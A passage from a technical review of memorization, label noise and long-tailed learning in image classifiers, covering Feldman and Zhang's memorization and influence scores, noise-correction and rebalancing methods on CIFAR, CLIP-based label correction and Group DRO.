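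### Measuring memorization and influence

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image datasets. They measured how much a model's prediction for a training example depends on having that example in the training set. For example i in a dataset S, with input x_i and recorded label y_i, the memorization is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

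The first term is the probability that a model h gets the recorded label right after training on all of S, and the second is the same probability after training without example i. The probabilities are over the randomness of the training method A, such as the network's starting parameters. The influence of i on a test example j replaces the training image with a test image:

$$\text{infl}(i,j)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

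Measuring these values directly means removing each example in turn and retraining many times, which would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so each example was in the training set of about 70% of the models. They estimated the values by comparing models trained with and without each example, using the same collection of models for every example. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The choice of 70% is a compromise, since larger subsets are closer to the full dataset but leave fewer models trained without a given example.

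Take again an unusual horse labeled "horse" and an ordinary horse labeled "donkey". Of 2,000 models, about 1,400 train on each image and 600 do not. With invented figures:

| | Unusual horse, labeled "horse" | Ordinary horse, labeled "donkey" |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label predicted, image in training | 98% | 98% |
| Recorded label predicted, image left out | 10% | 10% |
| Memorization | 0.88 | 0.88 |
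| Accuracy on a similar test image, image in training | 70% | 93% |
| Accuracy on a similar test image, image left out | 40% | 94% |
| Influence | 0.30 | −0.01 |

The unusual horse and the image mislabeled "donkey" both have a memorization score of 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88, so memorization doesn't distinguish them. We can identify the wrong label from influence instead, because the unusual horse helps the models recognize another horse like it, while the mislabeled image slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary horses.

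This comparison requires a similar, correctly labeled image in the test set. Without a similar image, a useful rare example has no measurable influence. If the test set contains a similar horse that is also mislabeled "donkey", the wrong training label will appear to help. This is a real possibility because the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet test sets both contain label errors.

### What Feldman and Zhang found

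On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6. As a group, the memorized examples helped accuracy more than random ones did, even though many were ambiguous or mislabeled. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most of the random examples were easy ones that the models didn't need. The experiment measures only the net effect of removing all the memorized examples, so removing just the mislabeled ones might have raised accuracy.

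The more specific prediction was that single memorized examples should each help with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
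| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 89% of the test images in these pairs depended strongly on only one training image. These are the cases in Feldman's theory where a learner cannot tell whether an example is useful, because it has seen no others of the same kind. The two images in most pairs also looked alike to people. MNIST has few pairs because its images vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

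Feldman and Zhang found stronger evidence by removing the training images that appeared in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, and retraining the network 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. These training images therefore improved accuracy almost entirely on the few test images that resembled them.

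Some of this benefit comes from how the datasets were made. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. Near-copies of training images would be rare in deployment, so test accuracy on these pairs overstates the value of memorization. But over 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar images that did not come from the same series.

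The pairs also include only a small share of the images the networks memorized. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorization above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them can appear in the pairs. The other 17,000 or so include mislabeled images, rare images without a counterpart among the 10,000 test images, and images whose effects were too small to detect. Low influence on a test set of this size is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong, and a developer who deleted every memorized image without a pair would probably lose many useful ones.

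The estimates are fairly stable. When Feldman and Zhang ran the CIFAR-100 search twice with 2,000 models each, about 82% of the pairs in each run also appeared in the other, and networks with different designs but similar accuracy memorized many of the same images. The main obstacle is the computation needed to train thousands of models. To reduce it, they tried training one network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster per model but found only 38 images with memorization above 0.25. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving one out of the last step made little difference.

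### Noisy labels on common and rare inputs

Feldman's theory explains why a learner should memorize some wrong labels but does not show how well a correction method would do on them. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) extended the theory to inputs that appear ℓ times in a dataset of n examples, each time with a separate noisy label. These repeats represent ℓ similar photographs, such as five pictures of the same kind of cat.

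Liu assumes that a network that memorizes noisy labels will reproduce their proportions. If one of three labels for an input is wrong, the model predicts the wrong class a third of the time. The harm is this share of wrong labels multiplied by the input's expected frequency, so the same share of errors does more damage on common inputs than on rare ones. For an input that appears ℓ times among n training examples, Liu proves a lower bound on the harm that grows with ℓ²/n² and also depends on how much of the population has frequencies near ℓ/n. If that second factor stays the same, the bound is about a hundred times higher for an input that appears 100 times than for one that appears 10 times. The actual harm may grow more slowly, since this is only a lower bound. The bound is also zero at ℓ = 1, where Feldman's result gives a harm on the order of 1/n.

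Common inputs are also easier to correct. Liu first analyzes loss correction with the inverse of the noise transition matrix, the backward version that Patrini and colleagues compared with forward correction. For two classes, it has the same effect as training on a corrected label. If a share p of an input's labels is correct and annotators get both classes wrong at rate e, the corrected label gives the true class a probability of

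$$\frac{p-e}{1-2e}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose that e is 0.3. If two of three labels are correct, the correction raises the probability of the true class from 0.67 to 0.92. If only one of three is correct, it lowers the probability from 0.33 to 0.08. The correction thus strengthens whichever label has the majority, which is usually the right one when there are many labels but is often wrong when there are few.

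Peer loss has the same weakness. Liu and Guo introduced it in 2020 as a method that does not require the noise rates. For each training example (x, ỹ), where ỹ is the noisy label, it draws two other examples at random, takes the input x₁ from one and the label ỹ₂ from the other, and subtracts the loss on this mismatched pair:

$$\ell_{\text{peer}}=\ell(h(x),\tilde y)-\ell(h(x_1),\tilde y_2)$$

A model can do well on the mismatched pairs by predicting the most common labels for every input, and the subtraction removes the reward for doing so. On average, the loss pushes the model towards any label that is more frequent for a given input than in the whole dataset, until the model predicts it with near certainty. With two equally common classes and equal noise rates, this is the majority label for the input, even if that label is wrong.

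The size of the problem follows from Liu's formulas and the binomial distribution. The table assumes two equally common classes and 30% wrong labels:

| Appearances of the input | Chance that either method does worse than memorizing | Average error, memorizing | Average error, loss correction | Average error, peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 19% | 30% | 24% | 22% |
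| 21 | 3% | 30% | 10% | 3% |

When an input appears only once, both methods can only memorize its label. When an input appears three times, both methods do worse than memorizing about a fifth of the time, although they still lower the average error. Liu's theorems show that the methods can fail on rare inputs with substantial probability, which is a weaker claim than that they do more harm than good on those inputs.

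The differences in average error also depend on Liu's assumption that a model picks its answer at random according to the predicted probabilities. Classifiers usually pick the most probable class instead. In this example, such a classifier would predict the majority label with or without correction, and would be wrong on 22% of the inputs that appear three times.

Liu suggests label smoothing as a safer choice for rare inputs. It mixes each recorded label with a uniform distribution over the classes, so the model never becomes fully certain of a single wrong label, but it also weakens correct labels. If 30% of labels are wrong and smoothing moves a tenth of the probability to the other class, the average error on inputs that appear once rises from 30% to 34% by Liu's measure. Smoothing lowers the average error on such inputs only if most of their labels are wrong.

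The analysis assumes a known noise rate and independent errors, but rare images may well have higher noise rates because people find them harder to recognize. That would make a wrong majority more likely where labels are scarce. Methods that combine noise correction with special treatment of rare classes try to address this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR.

### Limits of the theory and later tests

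In 2017, Arpit and colleagues reported that several forms of regularization, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data, made networks worse at fitting random labels without much loss of accuracy on real labels. This seemed to show that networks do not need to memorize. Feldman replies that nearly all these networks still fit their real training labels almost perfectly, so they could have memorized the rare examples. For the only two methods that left some real labels unfitted, test accuracy was linked to how well the networks fit random labels.

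In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training directly discourages memorization. They gave every training image an extra random label and added an output layer to predict it. Since these labels have no pattern, the layer can succeed only if the network has kept information specific to each image. On ImageNet, the layer learned about 70% of the random labels when attached to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

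They then penalized the network whenever the extra layer succeeded, which brought the layer's accuracy down to chance. The transformer's test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. With a different network on CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds, which fits Feldman's theory. But the two experiments differed in both dataset and network, so either could explain the different results. The ImageNet result does not directly contradict Feldman and Zhang's, because they measured the memorization of recorded labels, whereas the penalty discourages keeping any image-specific information.

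Other work questions whether memorized examples help only with close matches in the test set. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features. A search for pairs of similar images could miss this benefit, which may be spread thinly over many test images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks needed fewer passes over each example to memorize random labels when the dataset was larger, even when the images were random pixels. This suggests that memorizing one example can make it easier to memorize others, an interaction that scores for single examples do not measure.

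Measures that need less compute can find many of the same examples, but they do not distinguish rare examples from mislabeled ones. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) ranked training images by how poorly their position among the network's outputs matched the rest of their class. Nearly all of the 32 lowest-ranked images had a memorization of 1.00 by Feldman and Zhang's method, but rare and mislabeled images could both match their class poorly.

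*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys several other substitutes. One adds up an example's errors over a single training run. This total has a correlation of 0.85 with a score for how often models that weren't trained on the example predict it correctly. That second score is usually close to one minus the memorization, so it has the same ambiguity. The survey criticizes existing work for treating rare and noisy examples alike, and recommends that methods separate rare classes, unusual members of a class and errors. It also describes a possible test from Carlini and colleagues, in which valid rare examples get more consistent predictions from different models than outliers do, and better withstand small deliberate changes to the image.

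Even a correctly labeled rare example may not teach the model anything about its group. *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, by Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, describes models that reach zero training loss by memorizing examples instead of learning the true pattern. Suppose a network learns to recognize cows by the grass behind them and memorizes the few training images of cows on beaches. Reducing the training loss then no longer requires learning what cows look like, and the network will still fail on new cows on beaches. Bayat and colleagues propose using a reference model's predictions on examples it has not trained on, since these reveal failures that don't show up in the training loss.

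## Training on long-tailed CIFAR data with wrong labels

Liu's analysis suggests that noise correction is least reliable where examples are scarce. To test methods on data with rare classes and wrong labels, researchers need to know which classes and labels those are. They usually make such data from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes are all the same size and whose original labels they treat as correct.

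### How researchers make the data

They begin by deleting images. If the original dataset has n images in each of K classes, class k keeps

$$n_k=n\,r^{-(k-1)/(K-1)}$$

Here r is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Common values are 10, 50 and 100. In CIFAR-100, where n is 500, a ratio of 100 leaves 500 images in the largest class, about 50 in a middle one and 5 in the smallest. About 10,900 of the 50,000 training images remain.

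Next they replace some share of the labels, usually between 10% and 60%, called the noise ratio. In symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. In joint noise, the probability of each wrong class is proportional to its size. In asymmetric noise, every mislabeled image in a class gets the label of the same other class. The test set stays balanced and correctly labeled, so a class with five training images counts as much as one with 500.

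The type of noise can matter more than the noise ratio. In CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 20% noise, four of the smallest class's five images keep their label. Under joint noise, about one image from another class wrongly gets that label, so a fifth of the images with the label are mislabeled. Under symmetric noise, about 22 images wrongly get it, and the mislabeled share rises to 85%.

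Symmetric noise also hides the imbalance. In CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% symmetric noise, the smallest class has about 25 correctly labeled images and nearly 690 mislabeled ones. By recorded label, the largest class is only four times the size of the smallest, so a developer who counts labels would think the dataset is almost balanced.

### Why selecting and rebalancing go wrong

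Small-loss selection, as in Co-teaching, applies the same loss cutoff to all classes. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, explain why this removes rare classes: a model that has seen few examples of a class gives even its correct labels a low probability, and therefore a high loss. Suppose that correct labels get an average probability of 0.8 in a common class and 0.2 in a rare one, while wrong labels get 0.05. Discarding labels below 0.3 removes most of the wrong labels, but also most of the rare class. This hurts accuracy if, as Feldman argues, a model must memorize single rare examples to do well on others like them.

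Co-teaching did slightly worse than ordinary training at nine of ten settings in the results Li and colleagues collected for CIFAR-100 with joint noise. With an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% noise, it reached 13.5% accuracy, compared with 14.2% for ordinary training.

Rebalancing has the opposite problem. A common form weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its recorded class, so that all classes have the same total weight. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise and an imbalance ratio of 100, this raises the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 20% to about 39%, because most labels in the small classes are wrong. Under joint noise, their share stays near 20%.

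Logit adjustment, another form of rebalancing, adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training data to the model's score for that class during training. The model must then learn higher scores for rare classes to predict them. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% label noise. It raised accuracy from 37.4% to 42.2% under joint noise but lowered it from 36.4% to 27.3% under symmetric noise, probably because the recorded class sizes were badly wrong in the symmetric case.

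Combining a noise-robust method with an imbalance-robust one does not remove the conflict that Ren and colleagues described, because the two still treat examples with large losses in opposite ways. *Dual-granularity Sinkhorn Distillation for Enhanced Learning from Long-tailed Noisy Data* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training one model of each kind. The noise-robust model guides the label of each image, and the imbalance-robust model sets how many images each class should have in total.

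Correcting labels can fail too, even when it removes half of the errors. Li and colleagues took CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 10 and 50% joint noise, and corrected the labels in several ways before fine-tuning CLIP on them:

| Training labels | Wrong overall | Wrong in the rarest classes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 50% | about 50% | 79.5% |
| Same rule for all classes, first setting | 24% | 70% | 79.6% |
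| Same rule for all classes, second setting | 25% | 59% | 76.8% |
| CARE, stricter for rare classes | 28% | 31% | 80.9% |
| True labels | 0% | 0% | 84.8% |

The 50% error rate for the rarest classes before correction follows from the definition of joint noise, which gives every class about the same error rate. Correcting labels with one rule for all classes therefore seems to have made the rarest classes' labels worse while improving the rest. A developer who tracked only the overall error rate would have chosen the first setting over CARE.

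### What an example's training history shows

A single loss value cannot distinguish a rare example from a mislabeled one, so several methods look at how an example behaves over the whole of training. Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) introduced data maps in *Dataset Cartography*, which was about language data. A data map places each example by two numbers. One is the mean probability that the model gives to the recorded label over E epochs, and the other is the standard deviation of that probability:

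$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e(y_i\mid x_i)-\mu_i\right)^2}$$

Examples with a high mean and low variability are easy to learn. Those with high variability are ambiguous, and those with a low mean and low variability are hard to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that most examples were easy, that the ambiguous ones helped most on data unlike the training set, and that the hard ones often had wrong labels. With invented figures for five epochs:

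| Image | Probability of the recorded label | Mean | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common horse | 0.85, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Half-hidden horse | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Unusual horse | 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Horse labeled "donkey" | 0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The unusual horse and the mislabeled one have almost the same position on the data map. During training, the probability rises steadily for the unusual horse, but for the mislabeled one it falls before the network begins to memorize the label. The map cannot show this difference because the mean and standard deviation don't depend on the order of the values. A data map is useful for choosing which examples people should check, but deleting its hard region would remove rare examples along with errors.

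D'souza and colleagues used augmentation to make the training histories of rare and mislabeled images differ more, since extra copies help a model learn a rare image but only repeat a wrong label. When they augmented every image, the mislabeled ones still rose in the ranking late in training, as the network memorized them. When they augmented only the lowest-ranked fifth of images after the third epoch, rare and mislabeled images stayed separated in the ranking until training ended.

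The effect on accuracy was less consistent. In the versions where rare images appeared once and typical images twice, augmenting only the lowest-ranked fifth gave 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 67.7% for augmenting everything. On CIFAR-100 it did worse, with 48.8% against 54.3%, possibly because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, so the typical images need extra copies too.

These datasets also had a much milder tail than a dataset with an imbalance ratio of 100, since every class had the same number of images before the labels were shuffled. A flipped photograph of an unusual horse still shows the same horse, and if such copies don't help the model recognize it, the photograph's history will look like that of a wrongly labeled image.

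Siddiqui and colleagues' method compares an example's whole loss history with the histories of known examples, called probes. They tested it on 250 other ImageNet examples of each kind. With the four kinds that were easiest to separate, the method put about 82% of these examples in the right category. With six kinds, it put about 78% in the right category, and it mostly confused randomly labeled images with images from outside the classes. A developer might relabel a mislabeled image, but no label in the list would be right for an image from outside the classes.

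Siddiqui and colleagues also used the method to choose training examples from Clothing1M, a collection of about a million clothing photographs with many real label errors. They scored each example by

$$\frac{p(\text{clean})+1-p(\text{recorded label})}{2}$$

where p(clean) is the share of the most similar probes that are clean. Suppose that p(clean) is 0.8 for an unusual image, 0.1 for a mislabeled one and 0.95 for a common one, and that the model gives their recorded labels probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.98. The scores are 0.88, 0.53 and 0.49, so the unusual image comes first. Training on the top tenth of each batch was about ten times faster than training on a random tenth. Choosing the highest losses did badly because many of those labels were wrong.

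The method depends on how well its probes match the dataset's faults. Siddiqui and colleagues gave their mislabeled probes random labels. If annotators instead label alligators as "crocodile", the loss on those images may fall gradually, as it does for atypical images, and the method would then treat the errors as rare examples. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate kinds of example with similar loss histories.

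### The fairness regularizer

Wei and colleagues penalize a model when it does much better on some groups than on others, without trying to decide which examples are rare and which are mislabeled. They did this because methods for noise or imbalance often help some groups and harm others. To show this, they trained networks on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, such as "aquatic mammals", and measured accuracy on the 100 narrower ones, such as "otter". The imbalance ratio was 100 and 25.6% of the labels were wrong.

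Label smoothing brought accuracy close to zero on groups where ordinary training scored below 50%, and raised it on the others. Peer loss tended to do the reverse, lowering accuracy on groups above 50%. The drop from label smoothing is less surprising given that, by Liu's measure, the method helps on isolated inputs only if most of their labels are wrong.

Small groups also matter more when labels are noisy. Using a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, Wei and colleagues removed all the images of one small group at a time and retrained the model each time. This changed accuracy on the other groups more than the same removals did with clean labels.

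The penalty needs groups, and the recorded classes are a poor choice because some of the labels are wrong. Wei and colleagues instead pass each image through a network already trained on ImageNet and cluster the resulting features, so that images which look alike fall into the same group. The recorded labels play no part in this step. For each group i, the penalty measures how far the group's accuracy on the recorded labels ỹ lies from the average:

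$$\text{Dist}_i=\left|P(f(x)=\tilde y\mid G=i)-P(f(x)=\tilde y)\right|$$

$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x),\tilde y)\right]+\lambda\sum_i\text{Dist}_i$$

Accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. The method instead uses the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels. The strength λ is fixed and the same for all groups. Wei and colleagues chose not to raise it for groups that perform worse, because this could emphasize the worst group so much that performance on the others would drop.

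With only two groups, the penalty is λ times the gap between the average probabilities the model gives to recorded labels in each group. If the average is 0.8 in the common group and 0.4 in the rare one, the gap is 0.4. Raising the probability in the rare group reduces the penalty, but so does lowering it in the common group. The ordinary loss discourages lowering it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to that loss.

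Wei and colleagues added the penalty to ordinary training and five other losses, including label smoothing, focal loss, peer loss and logit adjustment. They used joint and symmetric noise at 20% and 50%, with imbalance ratios of 10, 50 and 100. They formed groups in two ways: as many clusters as there are classes, or just two groups, one about five times the size of the other. The table shows some of the accuracies for ordinary training:

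| Dataset | Noise | Imbalance ratio | No penalty | Clusters | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Joint, 20% | 10 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| | Joint, 20% | 100 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| | Joint, 50% | 100 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 39.7 |
| | Symmetric, 50% | 100 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Joint, 20% | 10 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| | Joint, 20% | 100 | 27.0 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| | Joint, 50% | 100 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 15.9 |
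| | Symmetric, 50% | 100 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 19.1 |

The increase from 4.8% to 19.1% probably reflects a failed baseline, since label smoothing alone reached 19.4% in that setting. Excluding it, using two groups raised the accuracy of ordinary training by an average of 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. Across all six losses, using two groups helped in 123 of 144 comparisons, and using clusters helped in 100. Clusters did less well on CIFAR-100, where a batch of 128 images has only about one image from each of the 100 groups, too few to estimate a group's average.

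The penalty did not help logit adjustment under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise and an imbalance ratio of 100, it lowered accuracy from 27.3% to about 22%. All these figures are the best test accuracies the networks reached during training, so a developer without clean test labels should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

### Why a penalty on noisy labels can help

It may seem odd that fitting groups equally well to partly wrong labels improves accuracy on the right ones. Suppose that a share e of the labels in a group is wrong, that all K − 1 wrong classes are equally likely, and that the errors are unrelated to the model's predictions. If the model's true accuracy on the group is A, its accuracy on the recorded labels is

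$$\frac{e}{K-1}+A\left(1-\frac{eK}{K-1}\right)$$

With ten classes and 20% noise, true accuracies of 90% and 50% are measured as 72% and 41%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 31, but the weaker group still scores lower. As long as the groups have the same noise rate, reducing the measured gap also reduces the true gap. The penalty may also help by holding back the common group, where the network would otherwise memorize wrong labels. Wei and colleagues sketch a related argument for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, in which noise adds a bias to the error and the penalty reduces it.

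The argument fails if noise rates differ between groups. If one group has 20% noise, another has 40%, and the model's true accuracy is 90% on both, its accuracy on the recorded labels is 72% and 54%. The penalty treats the noisier group as neglected and pushes the model to fit its labels more closely, including the wrong ones. The penalty also stops working once the network has memorized every label, because all groups then score 100%.

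The CIFAR experiments avoid the problem of unequal noise because both kinds of artificial noise change the labels of every true class at the same rate. Clusters of similar images therefore have roughly equal noise. Human annotators, however, may well make more errors on unfamiliar things.

On Clothing1M, whose label errors are real, the penalty at its default strength raised accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.31 points, depending on the loss. Unequal noise could be one reason the gains were so small. Li and colleagues, who gained only 0.2 points there with CARE, offer another: even the smallest class has 19,743 training images, so the dataset has no rare classes of the kind these methods are meant to help.

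### Bringing in knowledge from outside the dataset

The fairness regularizer uses a pretrained network only to form groups, but other methods use learned features or predictions to judge the labels. RCAL starts with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. According to Hong and colleagues, it then adjusts the distributions of these features to recover what clean data would look like, and trains a classifier on the result.

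CARE combines three sources of evidence about each image's class, called experts. The text expert is the original CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, which compares an image with the class names. The image expert is a copy of CLIP's image network that is being fine-tuned on the noisy data. The third expert is the recorded label. In every epoch, each expert adds to a running score for the classes it supports, and the class with the highest total becomes the training label.

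The recorded label adds 1 to its class each epoch. Suppose that for the horse labeled "donkey", the text expert gives "horse" a probability of 0.7, the image expert gives it 0.6, and neither has "donkey" on its shortlist. "Horse" then gains 1.3 per epoch and "donkey" gains 1. Since "donkey" starts with a lead of 1, the label changes in the fourth epoch. A single expert can never outweigh the recorded label, because its probability is below 1. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding one expert left the noise ratio at 50%, while adding both lowered it to 27.8%.

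The shortlist's length is about the fourth root of the number of images in the class, so a class with 500 images gets a shortlist of four and a class with five gets only the top prediction. The stricter rule for rare classes keeps weak predictions from adding up to a wrong correction. But if both experts mistake an unusual horse for a zebra, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, CARE will replace a correct label. Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the two experts err independently, which is doubtful when both come from CLIP.

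In one test with half the labels wrong, CARE lowered the share of wrong labels in the rarest classes from 73% to 53% and raised accuracy on those classes from 72.3% to 77.3%. Accuracy on the largest classes fell from 83.4% to 81.8%.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance*, describe a simpler use of CLIP called Weak Teacher Supervision (WTS). It keeps the recorded labels but sometimes mixes them with the original CLIP's predictions. For each batch, it measures how often the two agree. If agreement is above a threshold, training uses only the recorded labels. Otherwise the target for each image is

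$$a\times\text{recorded label}+(1-a)\times\text{CLIP's probabilities}$$

where a is a random number between 0 and 1 that averages 0.5. If CLIP gives the mislabeled horse 0.7 for "horse" and 0.05 for "donkey", an a of 0.5 gives a target of 0.35 for "horse" and 0.525 for "donkey". The wrong label still leads, but the model no longer learns to be certain of it.

CLIP is often wrong on CIFAR-100, but its errors depend little on how common a class is in the training set. With an imbalance ratio of 100, it correctly classified 66.8% of training images in the largest classes and 60.6% in the smallest. CLIP can therefore help distinguish rare images from mislabeled ones. Its own training data probably included many otters, even if the dataset has only five.

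The table compares the methods on CIFAR-100 with joint noise. Both CLIP methods use logit adjustment, and each appears below the baseline from its own experiments:

| Method | Ratio 10, 30% noise | Ratio 10, 50% noise | Ratio 100, 30% noise | Ratio 100, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.4 | 26.2 | 21.8 | 14.2 |
| RCAL | 51.7 | 44.4 | 36.6 | 30.3 |
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
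| Fine-tuned CLIP | 82.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP with CARE | 83.0 | 80.7 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, repeated for WTS | 82.0 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP with WTS | 83.2 | 80.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |

At the hardest setting, CARE beats RCAL by 46 points, but fine-tuned CLIP without CARE beats RCAL by 45. The methods use different networks under the same noise settings, so the table gives little evidence about whether agreement among experts works better than adjusting features. A fairer comparison adds CARE to TABASCO, a method for noisy long-tailed data that does not use CLIP. CARE raised TABASCO's accuracy from 59.4% to 60.3% with 20% asymmetric noise, and from 56.5% to 57.2% with 40% symmetric noise.

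Outside knowledge is most valuable when wrong labels outnumber right ones. With 60% asymmetric noise and an imbalance ratio of 10, most images of each class carry the same wrong label, and nothing in the dataset shows which label is correct. Fine-tuned CLIP fell to 47.1%, and WTS raised this only to 48.8%. CLIP scores 64.4% without fine-tuning, so a developer who suspected this much noise would have done better not to train on the labels.

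### How far artificial noise can be trusted

Gains tend to be smaller with real label errors. With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100 and an imbalance ratio of 10, CARE added 3.2 points to fine-tuned CLIP and WTS added 1.2. On a long-tailed mini-ImageNet with 40% wrong labels from the web and an imbalance ratio of 100, CARE added 1.1 points and WTS added 1.4. On WebVision-50, a set of web images with natural label errors, CARE added 0.2 points and WTS added nothing.

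Small differences between the two methods' results are also weak evidence that one is better, because their experiments report very different accuracies for the same baseline. On the same mini-ImageNet data, CLIP without fine-tuning has an accuracy of 54.0% in the CARE experiments and 77.1% in the WTS experiments.

The faults in WebVision-50 differ from those in noisy CIFAR in both kind and amount. According to Li and colleagues, about 5% of its images have the wrong class label, while 24% belong to none of the classes. Its largest class is only about seven times the size of its smallest. Flipping labels in CIFAR does not add images from outside the classes, so success on noisy CIFAR does not show that a method can recognize such images. CARE would have to assign each of them to one of the classes. Siddiqui and colleagues' probes often confused such images with mislabeled ones.

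## Protecting small groups when the data contain outliers

In the long-tailed versions of CIFAR, the rare groups are whole classes. In other datasets every class is common, but some combinations of a class with a background or another attribute are rare. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) built one such dataset, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of the waterbirds in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. They also trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. CelebA's 162,770 training images include 22,880 of blond women but only 1,387 of blond men, according to *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021).

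| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | Women, not blond | 71,629 (44.0%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | Men, not blond | 66,874 (41.1%) |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | Blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly and get every bird in the two small groups wrong.

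### Group DRO

If every training image has a group label, a developer can train for the group with the highest loss. This is Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues write as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\mid G=g\right]$$

The fairness regularizer adds a penalty for gaps between groups to the average loss, whereas Group DRO replaces the average loss altogether. To keep training stable, it does not jump to whichever group is worst at the moment. It keeps a weight q_g for each group and raises the weight gradually while the group's loss L_g is high:

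$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h}q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The model then takes a training step on the weighted sum of the group losses. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups each start with a weight of 0.25 and the step size η is 0.5. If the loss is 0.1 on both large groups, 0.5 on landbirds on water and 2.0 on waterbirds on land, the last group's weight rises to 0.45 after one step. If the losses stay the same, it reaches 0.66 after two. In ordinary training, that group's 56 images have 1.2% of the weight throughout.

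Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO under standard settings and under a strong penalty on large parameters. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy:

| Dataset | Training | Standard: average | Standard: worst | Strong penalty: average | Strong penalty: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| | Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
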